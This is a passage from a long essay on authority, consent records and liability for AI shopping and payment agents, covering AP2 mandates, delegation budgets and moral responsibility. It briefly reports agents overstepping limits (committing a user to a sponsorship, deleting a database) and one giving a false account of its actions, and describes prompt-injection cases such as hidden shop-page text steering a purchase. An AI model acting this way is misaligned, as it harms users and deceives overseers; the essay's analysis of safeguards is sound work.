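At 10:02 the provider turns the user's request into limits, the user approves them and the provider signs the record. The agent visits three shops, and its requests carry the task reference. At 10:09 it tries to order a shirt from the third shop through the account that the user connected weeks ago. The token is valid, as it was in the original dispute. This time the shop also checks the signed record, finds that the task doesn't allow a purchase and refuses the order. The shop stores the agent's identifier, the task reference, the rule it applied, the time and the outcome. The payment service never receives a charge. The user gets a short receipt in plain language, which says that the agent tried to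 buy a shirt and the shop blocked it.

Now suppose the shop receives the record but takes the order without checking it. The payment service stores the charge under the same task reference, and the provider has the user's words and the approved limits. Anyone who puts the three records together can see that the charge belongs to a task in which the user had ruled out buying.

The record would also strengthen the user's legal position. A shop that had received a signed ban on buying would struggle to rely on apparent authority. The user would have a better chance under the UN model law's optional exception too, because the shop should have known that the order was unexpected. The record helps the user much more if it reaches the shop before the order than after it.

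All this fails if the agent leaves out the record and the shop accepts the order anyway. Shops would have to turn away agents that arrive without one, and some will be reluctant to lose the sales. The standards are also at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft paper on agents' identity and permissions in February 2026, but Luitel notes that its first effort would cover agents working inside organisations. Standards for consumer agents that move between companies would come later.

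AP2 partly meets Luitel's conditions. It ties an open mandate to one agent's key, sets limits, links the checkout to the payment and has companies check the limits before money moves. But it doesn't provide for a check before earlier steps, such as logging in to the shop.

### What the user meant and what the agent wrote

A fingerprint on the approval screen is good evidence that the user was there, but it doesn't prove that they read anything. The testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would all have left flawless records of consent. AP2 relies on the trusted screen to obtain informed consent but doesn't require a test of whether the user understood it. A saved copy of the screen helps a little, because a judge can see whether "no refunds" was in large type, in small type or missing.

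Courts generally hold people to documents they signed without reading, so a shop may not need to prove that the user understood the terms. The user's understanding matters more in deciding whether the user deserves blame, and in a complaint that the provider designed a misleading screen.

A record can also preserve the agent's mistake. In AP2, the agent works out what the user wants and then writes the contents of the mandates, and the specification doesn't cover the first step. Suppose a father asks for a white school shirt for his son, size 12, and the agent selects a women's size 12. The screen shows "White shirt, size 12" and the father approves it. Every signature is valid and the order is within every limit, but the shirt doesn't fit his son.

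The quickest way to find this mistake is to compare the mandate with what the father typed, but AP2's mandates have no standard field for the user's own words. Luitel therefore recommends that the provider keep the original request alongside the approved limits. Zhou and Zhang similarly argue that software that turns written requirements into automatic checks works correctly only if it preserves the intended restriction.

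The agent's later explanation can't replace a record, because it may be false, as the account from Replit's agent was. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects that retailers may need detailed evidence of how an agent made its decisions to defend disputes. Retailers won't normally have that evidence, because the agent ran on the provider's systems or the user's computer.

### If an outsider steers the agent

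AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. Their rules therefore treat every agent as a potential attacker and depend on the user's limits to contain the damage. That works well against a planted instruction to buy a $300 shirt when the limit is $30.

A consent record does not protect against an attack that stays within the user's limits. Suppose the user has approved either of two shops, and hidden text on one shop's page leads the agent to pay $29 there for a shirt that the other sells for $12. The shop and the wallet would find nothing wrong. An attacker who reaches the agent earlier, while it is still listing acceptable shirts, can even get a bad product onto the screen the user approves. In both cases, the consent record would show an authorised purchase.

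The evidence of manipulation is in the pages the agent read. A mandate doesn't include those pages, so investigators would need a separate log of what the agent saw and when. If the shop itself planted the manipulative text, that log might help the user escape the contract under the reasoning in *Quoine*.

### When the provider signs for the user

The signature on a user's mandate may come from the agent's provider rather than the user. AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, an outside issuer gives the user a digital credential, and a screen that the issuer vouches for uses it to sign. In the other, the agent's provider runs the screen and signs with its own key once the user has approved. The documentation describes the second as simpler, but other companies must then decide whether to trust each provider.

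If the user later says the screen never appeared, the provider's signature proves only that the provider's system recorded an approval. That record is reasonable evidence in a dispute between the user and the shop, since the provider may have no reason to favour either, but if the dispute is with the provider, the record is just the provider's own statement. A record issued by an outside party is more convincing, though everyone still has to trust that the screen showed what the user was signing.

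The provider must also keep its signing key away from the agent, because an agent that could use the key without going through the screen could sign its own permission to buy.

A signature reveals later changes only if the person making them doesn't have the key. If the shop changed its copy of the shirt record from "no purchase" to "purchase allowed", the signature would no longer match. The provider has the key, so it could make the same edit and sign the new version. The best protection is a copy held by someone else. In the trace above, the shop received the record at 10:09, so a different version from the provider would conflict with the shop's copy. If the agent had only searched, the provider might hold the only complete copy. The provider should therefore send the user a copy at the moment of approval.

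Signatures don't reveal missing records either. A provider can make gaps visible by including in each log entry a hash of the entry before it, so that deleting an entry breaks the chain. A consent record without a reliable time is also weak evidence, because the user could have added the limit after seeing the bill. AP2 makes creation and expiry times optional in its mandates but requires a creation time in every receipt.

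The entry for the agent also depends on the provider's honesty. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* warns that someone could register an agent with one model and secretly run another. The person behind MJ Rathbun openly switched between models from several companies, so a record that named only the model in use at launch would soon have been out of date.

### How much should the shop see?

A shop that saw the complete record would learn a great deal about its customer. The user's own words might mention an illness or a job interview, and the shop would learn from a $30 limit how much it can charge.

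AP2 reduces this risk by sending different information to different companies. The shop receives the checkout mandate, while the payment mandate, which contains the limit on the amount, goes to the wallet and the payment processor. The separation is weaker if the shop processes its own payments, as AP2 allows.

The agent can also hide parts of a mandate by replacing details with hashes and revealing only the details a company needs for its check. If the user has approved five shops, each shop can confirm that it is on the list without seeing the other four. The hashes include random values, so a shop can't work out the hidden names by hashing a list of its competitors and looking for a match.

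A task reference creates a different risk, because companies could use it to connect a person's activity across several services. Luitel recommends that the reference contain no name or account number, expire quickly and be visible only to the companies involved in the task.

Keeping a spending limit private has a legal drawback, because a $30 limit that the shop never sees does little to defeat apparent authority for a $45 order. AP2 addresses this by having the wallet refuse the payment, which is better for the user than winning an argument afterwards, provided the wallet checks the limit. It would make sense to leave the price limit to the wallet but show the shop any ban on buying, since the ban reveals nothing that would help the shop charge more.

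### Who gains from holding the log?

American statutes don't settle whether an agent exceeded its authority when the user and the provider disagree. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) concludes that the answer depends on "what the user said, what the agent understood, and what records exist". The provider is likely to hold most of this evidence, including the conversation, the approval and the agent's log, while the user may have only a screenshot.

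AP2 does little to correct this imbalance. Its specification lists who may be able to supply mandates and receipts in a dispute: the shopping agent, the shop, the wallet, the card network and the payment processor. The user isn't on the list and would probably have to ask the provider that runs the agent for them. AP2 also leaves open how long anyone must keep the records and how others can retrieve them. The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, includes a duty to keep records, but such a duty would help users only if they could obtain the provider's records.

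Shops also have much to gain. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a guide to using the mandates with a related shopping standard, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business. A customer who confirmed a clear screen will find it hard to disown the order. Under AP2, card networks are also expected to compare the signed mandate with the customer's complaint. A customer who approved a purchase without reading the screen may therefore be worse off with a good record than with no record.

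Users who set a clear limit gain the most from a record of consent. A signed record with a reliable timestamp would largely address the court's worry in *Martin v. American Express* about limits invented after the bill arrives. It would not have helped the homeowner with the roofer, because her instruction makes no difference under Regulation E.

Keeping the record somewhere else can weaken the provider's control of the evidence. EMVCo, the technical body that manages specifications for card payments, has published a draft framework for comment. Its proposed Intent Services would let the companies in a card payment register what a consumer authorised and retrieve it before, during or after the transaction. A shared service would make it harder for one company to lose or rewrite the record, but it would also gather information about what many people wanted to buy and on what terms.

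If a provider can't produce a record it should have kept, a court or card network could accept the user's account of the instruction unless other evidence contradicts it. Without such a rule, under the presumption version of the claim, the user could have to pay because the provider deleted the conversation.

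## Does the first authorisation still count months later, or after the agent delegates to others?

A consent record describes an agent, a purpose and a set of limits as they stood when the user approved them. Little can change during a 15-minute shirt search. But suppose that on 1 March 2026 a freelance designer gave an agent permission to pay her studio's regular bills, up to $500 a month. The provider later replaced the agent's model and added a tool for arranging credit. The agent also read a supplier's email saying that its invoices never need checking, and saved this as a rule. In August the designer closed the studio and took a job. In November the agent renewed the studio's software licence for $300. The March record was genuine, the account connection still worked and the payment was within the limit.

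*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this problem authorisation decay: a permission that was once valid becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as circumstances change. Researchers have paid it little attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority. Those 72 offered ways to grant and check permission, but almost none to withdraw it during a task or let it expire.

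### Which changes should need fresh consent?

If the agent asked the designer to consent again after every change, she would soon stop reading the requests. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) propose that the user decide at the start which kinds of change leave the permission in force, and also set an upper limit on what the agent may do. Any other kind of change would suspend the permission, even if the agent's next action is small.

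Below the ceiling, the agent's freedom can grow as it proves reliable. The designer might start it at $100 a month and let the software raise this to $300 after three months of correct payments. But going past $500 would require her approval, however good the agent's record. Zhang and Zhang insist on this because much of the evidence of good performance comes from the agent, which stands to gain from a good record. Paying ordinary bills correctly is also poor evidence that an agent will reject a fraudulent one.

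They identify six kinds of change that can make a permission stale. Applied to the designer's agent, their suggested responses look roughly like this:

| What changes | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | The provider replaces the model | Test the agent again, and continue only if the user accepted this kind of change |
| Tools and access | The agent gains a tool for arranging credit | Keep the old limits and ask before using the new tool |
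| Sub-agents | The agent passes invoices to a bookkeeping agent | Give the sub-agent only what its part of the job needs |
| Stage of the task | The agent moves from checking a bill to paying it | Require permission that covers the new stage |
| Sources the agent relies on | A line in an email becomes a saved rule | Record where the rule came from and review it before a large payment |
| Safeguards | The provider weakens the approval check | Stop until someone with authority over the safeguards approves |

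The model update is the hardest of these to handle through consent. The designer can't tell whether a new model reads invoices better or worse, so her approval would reflect very little judgement. It makes more sense for the provider to test the model on similar bills, tell her about the change and ask for her approval only if the agent's powers or safeguards are different. If the new model then pays bills that the old one would have questioned, her consent in March is weak evidence that she accepted that risk.

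*Anumati* applies a similar idea to agreements between agents and online services. An agent must reassess the terms it accepted earlier when its capabilities change, and consent starts over when the person behind the agent changes.

None of this detects that the studio has closed. The closure is the best reason to end the permission, but it doesn't change the agent, and Zhang and Zhang don't try to infer what a user wants. Someone therefore has to tell the software about the closure, or the permission has to expire.

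Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often permissions go stale. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, offers some evidence from 17 security advisories about flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In five, an approval stayed in force after the facts behind it changed. In the other 12, the facts had not changed, but the approval didn't cover what the agent did. Approvals that don't cover the agent's actions may therefore be a bigger problem than outdated ones, though advisories include only flaws that someone found and reported.

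### Expiry, renewal, revocation and supervision

An expiry date works even if nobody notices that anything has changed. If the designer's permission had lasted six months, it would have ended on 1 September, and the agent could not have renewed the licence. But a permission can also lapse while she still needs it, leaving an insurance bill unpaid.

An expiry date is a crude limit for a task with a clear end, because the access token may still work after the task is done. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that withdraws extra access as soon as the agent finishes the step that required it. Paying bills has no natural end, so the designer's agent also needs an expiry date.

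Renewal prompts avoid a sudden lapse but depend on people reading them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. People will probably click through a prompt with only the word "Continue?" too. A better prompt would list what has changed since March, including the new credit tool, and show the recent payments. The designer would then be much more likely to notice a bill for a studio she no longer runs.

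She can revoke the permission at once, but the revocation may not reach every system in time. A service needs notice that the agent's authority has ended before it can refuse the agent, just as a bank does before it can refuse a former helper. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) gives the example of a trading order that waits in a queue after approval. If the agent's trading limit falls before the order goes out, a system that relies on the old approval will still place it. He proposes numbering each version of the agent's authority and rejecting any order that carries an old number. He has tested this only with simulated trades.

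The authorisation check has to come just before the action takes effect, because agents don't reliably discover that they have lost permission. Santos-Grueiro tested five models whose instructions stated the authorisation rule. When they were told of a change in time, three of them avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, and the other two avoided a smaller share. When they weren't told, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change.

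Revoking an agent's authorisation doesn't undo all of its effects. Zhou and Zhang point out that withdrawing an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request it has already submitted or recall information that someone has already received. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that other agents may keep working as if the consent still holds.

A continuing duty to supervise takes into account what the user learns after launch. If the designer saw the $300 payment in November and did nothing, she would have a much weaker complaint about the same charge in December. The person who launched MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, also had reason to act once people reacted badly. Where the agent harms someone else, Gabison and Xian's category of negligent supervision could apply. But the designer can't supervise what nobody shows her, so the duty is reasonable only if the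 provider reports changes to the agent and lists the agent's actions.

### If the agent appoints a helper

Suppose the designer had hired a human bookkeeper, who passed the work to a cousin. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that an agent generally cannot appoint a sub-agent, with limited exceptions. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the bookkeeper needs actual or apparent authority to appoint one. The designer might have given permission expressly, or implied it by hiring a firm that obviously uses staff. California's Civil Code also lets an agent delegate purely mechanical acts, unless the principal has forbidden it.

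If the appointment is valid, the cousin's authorised acts bind the designer, and the bookkeeper is responsible to her for the cousin's conduct. So if the cousin pays a bill twice, the designer can claim from the bookkeeper, who can then claim from the cousin. If the bookkeeper had no authority to appoint anyone, California law treats the cousin as the bookkeeper's agent and not the designer's.

The result also depends on whom the helper works for. If the designer had asked the bookkeeper to find someone to work directly for her, that person would be the designer's agent, and the bookkeeper would usually be responsible only for choosing carelessly.

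These rules don't apply directly to software, but they suggest how to interpret a user's permission. Someone who launches an agent has probably accepted that it may divide the work among the provider's own sub-agents, much as a firm's client accepts that its staff will share the work. It is less clear that she agreed to let it send her invoices to another company's agent. The rule that whoever appoints a helper answers for it is also worth keeping, though when an AI agent appoints the helper, a company would have to answer in the agent's place. *Governing AI Agents* also raises the question of whether a sub-agent should report only to the agent that appointed it or to the user as well, which the rules for human agents don't settle for software.

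### Two grants of $300

Software can use a technique called attenuation to prevent each agent in a chain from passing on more authority than it has. The designer's agent could give a sub-agent permission to read invoices but not to pay them. A fraudulent instruction hidden in an invoice might still mislead the sub-agent, but it couldn't make the sub-agent send money. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the surrounding software works out the narrower permission, so the agent can't widen it.

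Attenuation limits what a helper can do but doesn't ensure that the helper gets an accurate account of what the user wants. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tested agents that build other AI software with the help of sub-agents. In 29 of 292 builds, the coordinating agent had a necessary detail but failed to pass it on. In one case, the missing detail was the name of a data field, and the finished contract-review program never received the contract. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a paper about robots, warns that agents in a chain may each interpret an instruction reasonably but together exceed what the person authorised.

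Attenuation can also fail to keep spending within a budget. Suppose that the designer, before closing her studio, gives her agent $500 for a farewell party. The agent allows one sub-agent to spend $300 on catering and another to spend $300 on a room. Each grant is smaller than $500, so both pass the attenuation check. The sub-agents then spend $280 and $290. Each stays within its own limit, but the total is $570, which is $70 over the budget.

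The budget in a delegation token often limits only that token. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, defines the budget as a ceiling for each token, not a running balance, and leaves total spending to other software.

One remedy is to require that the sub-agents' budgets add up to no more than the agent's own. The software would then reject the second $300 grant, because only $200 remained. *Agent Contracts* (2026) tested this rule with three research agents and found no violations in 50 trials. The rule doesn't guarantee that each agent stays within its share, though. In one trial, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) used 56,000 before the software stopped it.

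A fixed division can also block sensible purchases. If each sub-agent received $250, the caterer's $280 bill would be too high even if the room cost only $150. With a shared budget, both sub-agents draw on one balance, and the software reserves the money before each purchase:

| Event | Separate $300 limits | Shared $500 budget |
|---|---|---|
| One sub-agent requests $280 for catering | Approved | Approved, leaving $220 |
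| The other requests $290 for a room | Approved | Refused |
| It finds another room for $210 | Not needed | Approved, leaving $10 |
| Total spent | $570 | $490 |

Zhou and Zhang stress that the software must check the balance and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise both sub-agents could check at the same moment, see the same $500 and each spend it.

Lost messages can also cause overspending. Suppose the caterer's website receives the $280 payment request but doesn't reply. If the software assumes that the payment failed and returns the money to the balance, the other sub-agent can spend $290 on a room. If the catering payment then goes through late, the total is again $570. To prevent this, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, would keep the $280 reserved until reliable evidence shows whether the payment happened. Part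 of the budget could stay frozen indefinitely if that evidence never arrives.

Sub-agents that share a budget must also be able to reach the shared balance. If the connection fails, each can safely spend only money already set aside for it. Zhu and Wang support their design with proofs, limited model checks and simulated crashes, but not with evidence from real commerce. The design also works only if every payment goes through the software that enforces the budget. A sub-agent that used a card saved on a shop's website could avoid the limit.

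If the party costs $570, the caterer and the venue will probably both have good claims to payment, since each received an ordinary order. But the designer's agent overreached by granting its sub-agents $600 from a budget of $500. She should be able to rely on that against the agent's provider, even though neither sub-agent broke its own limit.

### How Google DeepMind would assign liability

In their February 2026 paper, Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule for long chains that resembles the law of sub-agency. Under their rule, an agent answers for the whole task it accepted, including any part it subcontracts. If the designer's agent hires an events agent, which hires a catering agent, and the caterer causes a loss, the claim is against the events agent, which can then seek repayment from the caterer. The events agent must also check the caterer's work and pass on signed evidence, so the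 designer's agent can verify that the work was checked without monitoring the caterer itself.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that a user can't reasonably audit an agent many links down a delegation chain. They therefore suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human for new authority. They want stricter firebreaks for actions that can't be undone, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database.

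Accepting liability means little unless a company or a fund can pay. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents put down a deposit before starting work, but a $50 deposit won't cover a $5,000 loss. Alternatively, the agent could ask the user for fresh consent before passing the task to strangers, but the user might approve out of habit, as happens with other permission requests. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger and warn against putting people in a delegation chain merely to absorb liability.

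The paper reports no experiments and leaves open whether companies would offer this insurance at a price users would pay, how often agents would have to stop, and whether people would understand what they were approving.

### A live map of permissions

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) focus on whether an agent still has permission when it acts. They represent people, agents and resources as points on a graph, and each delegation as a link between two of them. Before an agent opens a document, the software checks for an unbroken chain of valid delegations to the agent from a person who is allowed to open it. The agent must also have an active session, meaning a current period of work, in the part of the organisation that the document belongs to.

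The framework distinguishes six types of delegation:

- Full delegation has no restrictions.
- Scoped delegation covers only certain actions or resources.
- Conditional delegation depends on circumstances, such as using the company's network.
- Depth-bounded delegation limits how many times agents can pass the authority on, and a limit of zero forbids it.
- Temporal delegation has a start or end date.
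- Group delegation needs the approval of several people.

In one example, a software developer delegates to a planning agent, which gives one sub-agent permission to read documents and another permission to change code. If a document contains a malicious instruction to publish the code, the reading agent can't carry it out, because its chain of delegation doesn't include permission to publish.

The graph can change while the agents work. When a delegation expires or someone ends a session, the next check fails. If Alice loses her own access to a folder, agents that depend on her permission lose it too. This handles outdated permissions much better than a token whose contents stay fixed, but only when the change is recorded in the graph. The graph would not show that the designer had closed her studio, and a new model behind the same agent's name would pass the check unless someone had made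 the model version a condition. The graph also keeps no running total of money, so on its own it wouldn't prevent the two $300 grants.

Ibrahim and Li prove that, under their assumptions, an agent can gain access only through a person who already has it. They tested the system's speed on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 recorded relationships. Even in the largest test, half of all checks took less than seven milliseconds, although the agent rules roughly doubled the average check time. The delegation chains extended no more than two links beyond the first agent. Ibrahim and Li didn't test whether people set limits that match their wishes, and they leave a formal account of how scope should narrow along a chain to future work.

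## Is it fair to hold a person responsible at launch for what comes later?

In March 2026, the New York Times reported a case that Yao uses to examine liability for agents. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

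Courts can use contract law to decide what Heyneman owed. Whether he deserves blame is a moral question, and the answer affects how much the law can fairly require of people who launch agents.

### The argument for looking back

The argument for blaming the delegator has four steps:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. When an agent acts, its delegator often has neither control nor foresight. Heyneman was asleep and didn't know about the sponsorship.
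3. At launch, the delegator had some of both. Heyneman could have told the agent not to agree to any payment, and he probably knew that agents make mistakes.
4. So if he deserves blame for the sponsorship, the reason must lie in what he did at launch.

Philosophers call this tracing, and their standard example is a drunk driver who hits a cyclist. The driver may be too drunk to recognise any reason to stop. *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song* (2016) explains that this case is awkward for theories that make responsibility depend on the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Many defenders of these theories therefore add that the driver is to blame because he is responsible for getting drunk.

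Asking an agent to arrange some meetings usually isn't careless, unlike getting drunk before driving. Tracing can base responsibility on the launch only if the delegator did something wrong then, such as ignoring an earlier mistake or giving the agent far more access than it needed. If Heyneman made a sensible request and had no reason to expect the agent to commit him to a sponsorship, he did nothing at launch that would justify blaming him.

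### What must the delegator have foreseen?

In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) objects that many cases that seem suitable for tracing fail the knowledge condition, which requires a responsible person to have known enough about what they were doing. The drunk driver meets this condition, since everyone knows that drunk drivers hit people. The condition is harder to meet when the fault is in someone's character. Suppose a boy of 16 trains himself to ignore criticism, and at 40 he brushes aside a colleague's warning about a faulty ladder. Many people would blame him, but he could hardly have foreseen this at 16. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, revise the knowledge condition or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

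*Truth About Tracing*, a reply to Vargas, points out that such a case is a problem only if the person could not reasonably have foreseen the outcome at any suitable earlier time. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, also argues that tracing is much less problematic when we look more closely at the knowledge condition.

A lot depends on how precisely the person must have foreseen the outcome. In the earlier example of the restaurant owner, whose agent falsely told the public that a customer had a conviction for fraud, there are four possible standards:

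| Standard | This accusation of fraud | Some false claim about a customer |
|---|---|---|
| The owner actually foresaw it | Almost certainly not | Only if he had thought about the risk |
| The owner could reasonably have foreseen it | Probably not | Yes, since most people know that language models make things up |

The most plausible standard is the one at the bottom right. We blame a drunk driver for hitting a cyclist even though he could not have known which cyclist it would be. But if the type of outcome is too broad, the standard covers everything. Anyone can foresee that an agent will make "some mistake", and blaming delegators on that basis would bring back the strict version of the claim. A sensible limit is that the type must be narrow enough to suggest a precaution. For example, the owner can guard against false claims about customers by reading replies before they go out, but the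 only precaution against "some mistake" is to avoid agents altogether.

Yao accepts that people can foresee failures as a class, and that this helps show that someone had a duty to take care. But the delegator and the agent's developer could both foresee these failures, so we can't divide the fault between them by foresight alone.

Some philosophers reject tracing even for drunkenness. Tiffany (2025), in *Transferred Culpability and the Problem of Voluntary Intoxication*, criticises a provision of Canada's Criminal Code that lets fault in becoming intoxicated substitute for fault in the later act. Tiffany defends the principle that the fault and the act must coincide in time, and argues that it also rules out tracing in morality. Tiffany turns instead to the literature on moral luck, which is about whether chance should affect how much blame people deserve.

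Suppose two restaurant owners each launch a copy of the same agent without checking its replies, and only one copy defames a customer. If the owners are to blame for the careless launch, they deserve equal blame. That seems right to me as a judgement of character, but only one owner has a victim who needs compensation. People who are equally careless can therefore deserve the same blame but owe different amounts of compensation.

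Tracing doesn't support the strict version, which would make delegators answer for outcomes that nobody could have foreseen. It doesn't quite fit the scope version either, because an owner who saw the agent break its instructions last week and left it running can deserve blame when it does so again, even though the new reply is also outside the scope he set. The presumption version comes closest because it lets delegators defend themselves. But to do so they must show that another party was at fault, whereas under tracing a careful delegator would also be cleared if nobody was at fault.

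### When there may be nobody to blame

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that we can't fairly hold anyone responsible for what some machines do. A person who operates an ordinary machine as its maker specifies signals that they accept responsibility for the results. This is fair because they can learn what the machine will do from the manual or common knowledge. Matthias holds someone responsible if they use a candle properly and still burn down their house, but he holds the manufacturer responsible if the candle explodes, because people don't expect candles to explode.

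Machines that learn while in use don't fit this arrangement. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Nor could the manufacturer have removed all such errors in advance, because the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame people who lacked enough control, and unrealistic to give up such machines.

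Many agents don't retrain their underlying models while they work, but their users still have much the same difficulty predicting what the agents will do. A warning that an agent can make mistakes is a poor substitute for a manual, because the user still doesn't know which mistakes to expect. Launching an agent is therefore weaker evidence that a person accepts the results than lighting a candle is.

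Matthias's argument is less persuasive when software enforces firm limits. A user may not know which shirt an agent will choose, but can be confident that it won't spend $4,000 from an account that holds $200. People can control the worst outcome without predicting each step, so a user who could have set such a limit but didn't had more control than the owner of Matthias's lift.

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. The Davos case fits this fairly well, because Heyneman could have ruled out payments in his request, and the agent's provider could have made the software ask before committing him to one.

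### Can someone accept responsibility in advance?

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, suggest that a military commander could fill any responsibility gap by agreeing beforehand to take the blame and punishment for whatever autonomous robots do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. A ship's captain similarly accepts blame for the actions of the officers under her as part of the job. A commander who didn't trust the robots could refuse to deploy them.

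*A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2023) extends the proposal to all autonomous robots and to the person who activates one. This person can't know whether the robot will cause harm but knows that it could. Champagne and Tonkens consider it fairer for someone to accept this risk beforehand than for others to choose a culprit afterwards.

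Their proposal covers only machines that choose their own goals, which leaves out most of today's agents. They think ordinary ways of assigning responsibility are enough for less independent machines. An agent that buys eggs because its user asked for eggs is probably one of these.

Kiener objects that we can't fittingly blame a person who has done nothing wrong, even if they have declared that they accept blame. Champagne and Tonkens reply that the person who activated the robot contributed to the harm, because it would not have happened if they hadn't activated it. I find this reply weak, since many innocent acts are necessary for a later harm. The Davos sponsorship, for example, also depended on a businessman answering the agent's messages. A commander who deploys robots carelessly deserves blame whether or not she has signed a declaration. If she took every reasonable precaution and harm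 happens through bad luck, she has done nothing wrong, even if she signed.

A declaration can still create a duty to answer, which means explaining what happened and perhaps apologising and preventing a repeat. Kiener agrees that people involved in developing or using an AI system can take on this duty, and thinks they can do so before or after the harm. Champagne and Tonkens reject offers made afterwards, which they compare to a Hollywood celebrity asking to go to jail for the genocide in Darfur. But the celebrity had no part in the genocide, whereas Replit's chief executive ran the company whose agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database. When he accepted responsibility, he also offered a refund and promised to investigate, so his acceptance was worth having even though it came late.

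The strict version is therefore quite reasonable if it requires only an explanation. The restaurant owner can tell the customer what he asked the agent to do, correct the reply and switch the agent off, and none of this implies that he was careless. Blaming him for everything the agent wrote would be much harder to justify.

### Does a click count?

A user who launches an agent may have clicked to accept terms that make them responsible for whatever it does. Champagne and Tonkens set a higher standard for accepting responsibility in advance. The person must be informed and willing, and if someone forces them to accept, whoever forced them arguably becomes responsible instead. The acceptance must also be public, which Champagne and Tonkens compare to the need for a witness at a marriage.

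Clicking to launch an agent usually doesn't meet this standard. A commander can order more tests or delay the deployment, but a consumer accepts fixed terms for software they can't inspect. An employee whose manager tells them to use an agent hasn't accepted the risk freely, so on this reasoning responsibility should move to the employer. A commander who vouches for her robots also makes a promise to the people they might hurt, whereas a user who accepts a provider's terms mainly protects the provider. The customer whom the restaurant's agent defamed, for example, never saw the owner accept anything.

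Yao argues that a user who knowingly puts an agent into autonomous mode may bear a larger share of the fault, provided that the choice was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. Someone who reads a clear warning and then allows purchases of up to $500 has accepted much of the risk within that limit. But Yao would not treat permission to "send replies autonomously" as permission to invent damaging accusations about other people. Yao also thinks that a single prompt at set-up is of little use for agents that keep working over long periods.

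Clicking to accept therefore supports the scope version. It can make users responsible for the risks the screen described, and a better screen would let them accept more risks. The strict version would require a public, well-informed promise, which very few users have made.

### Blaming the nearest human

In 2018, a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel, streaming a television show, and prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide. Champagne and Tonkens begin with this case and cite Elish (2019), who observes that when machines cause harm, people currently blame the nearest human operator.

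Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame similarly protects the technology and the company behind it.

Elish's warning applies less to Vasquez, who could have watched the road, than to someone who tried to pay attention but had little chance of preventing the harm. The developer who approves 200 commands a day is often in this position. Their name is on every approval, yet most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed a plainly dangerous command even early in a session. Being closest to the harm is poor evidence that a person could have controlled it. It is fairer to ask what each person could realistically have changed, which may shift responsibility to whoever designed the approval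 process.

The usual reply is that someone must have a reason to take care. Champagne and Tonkens expect that a person facing punishment will train a robot for longer, or leave it switched off if they can't trust it. They accept that the threat of punishment might keep some useful machines in storage, but suggest that less autonomous ones could offer most of the same benefits.

The reply works well for a commander or a company, which can test and change the machine, but only partly for ordinary users. Heyneman can write a clearer request or choose an agent with a spending limit, and the prospect of a bill gives him a reason to do both, but it can't make him better at fixing a model. Also holding him responsible for faults that only the provider could have prevented gives him no further way to be careful, and it gives the provider less reason to fix them.

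The incentive argument gives a reason to make delegators pay, but it doesn't show that they deserve blame. As an argument about payment, it favours the presumption version, because delegators who know that precautions will help their defence have a reason to take them. Elish's warning counts against the strict version, under which delegators are held responsible even if they could have done nothing to prevent the harm.

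### Who gets punished for a delegated choice?

Experiments can show whom people actually blame, as distinct from whom they should blame. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) had 920 students in Zurich play one of seven versions of a game that involved no AI. Each group of four had 20 points to divide, and each point was worth 3 Swiss francs in most versions. Player A could choose a fair split, which gave everyone 5 points, or an unfair one, which gave 9 each to A and B and 1 each to the other two. In some versions, A could instead pass the choice to B, who then had to make it.

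In the versions with punishment, the software randomly picked one of the two players who would lose from an unfair split. That player could spend 1 point to take up to 7 points in total from the others. A risked punishment for choosing the unfair split directly, but when A delegated and B chose it, the players punished mainly B and hardly punished A.

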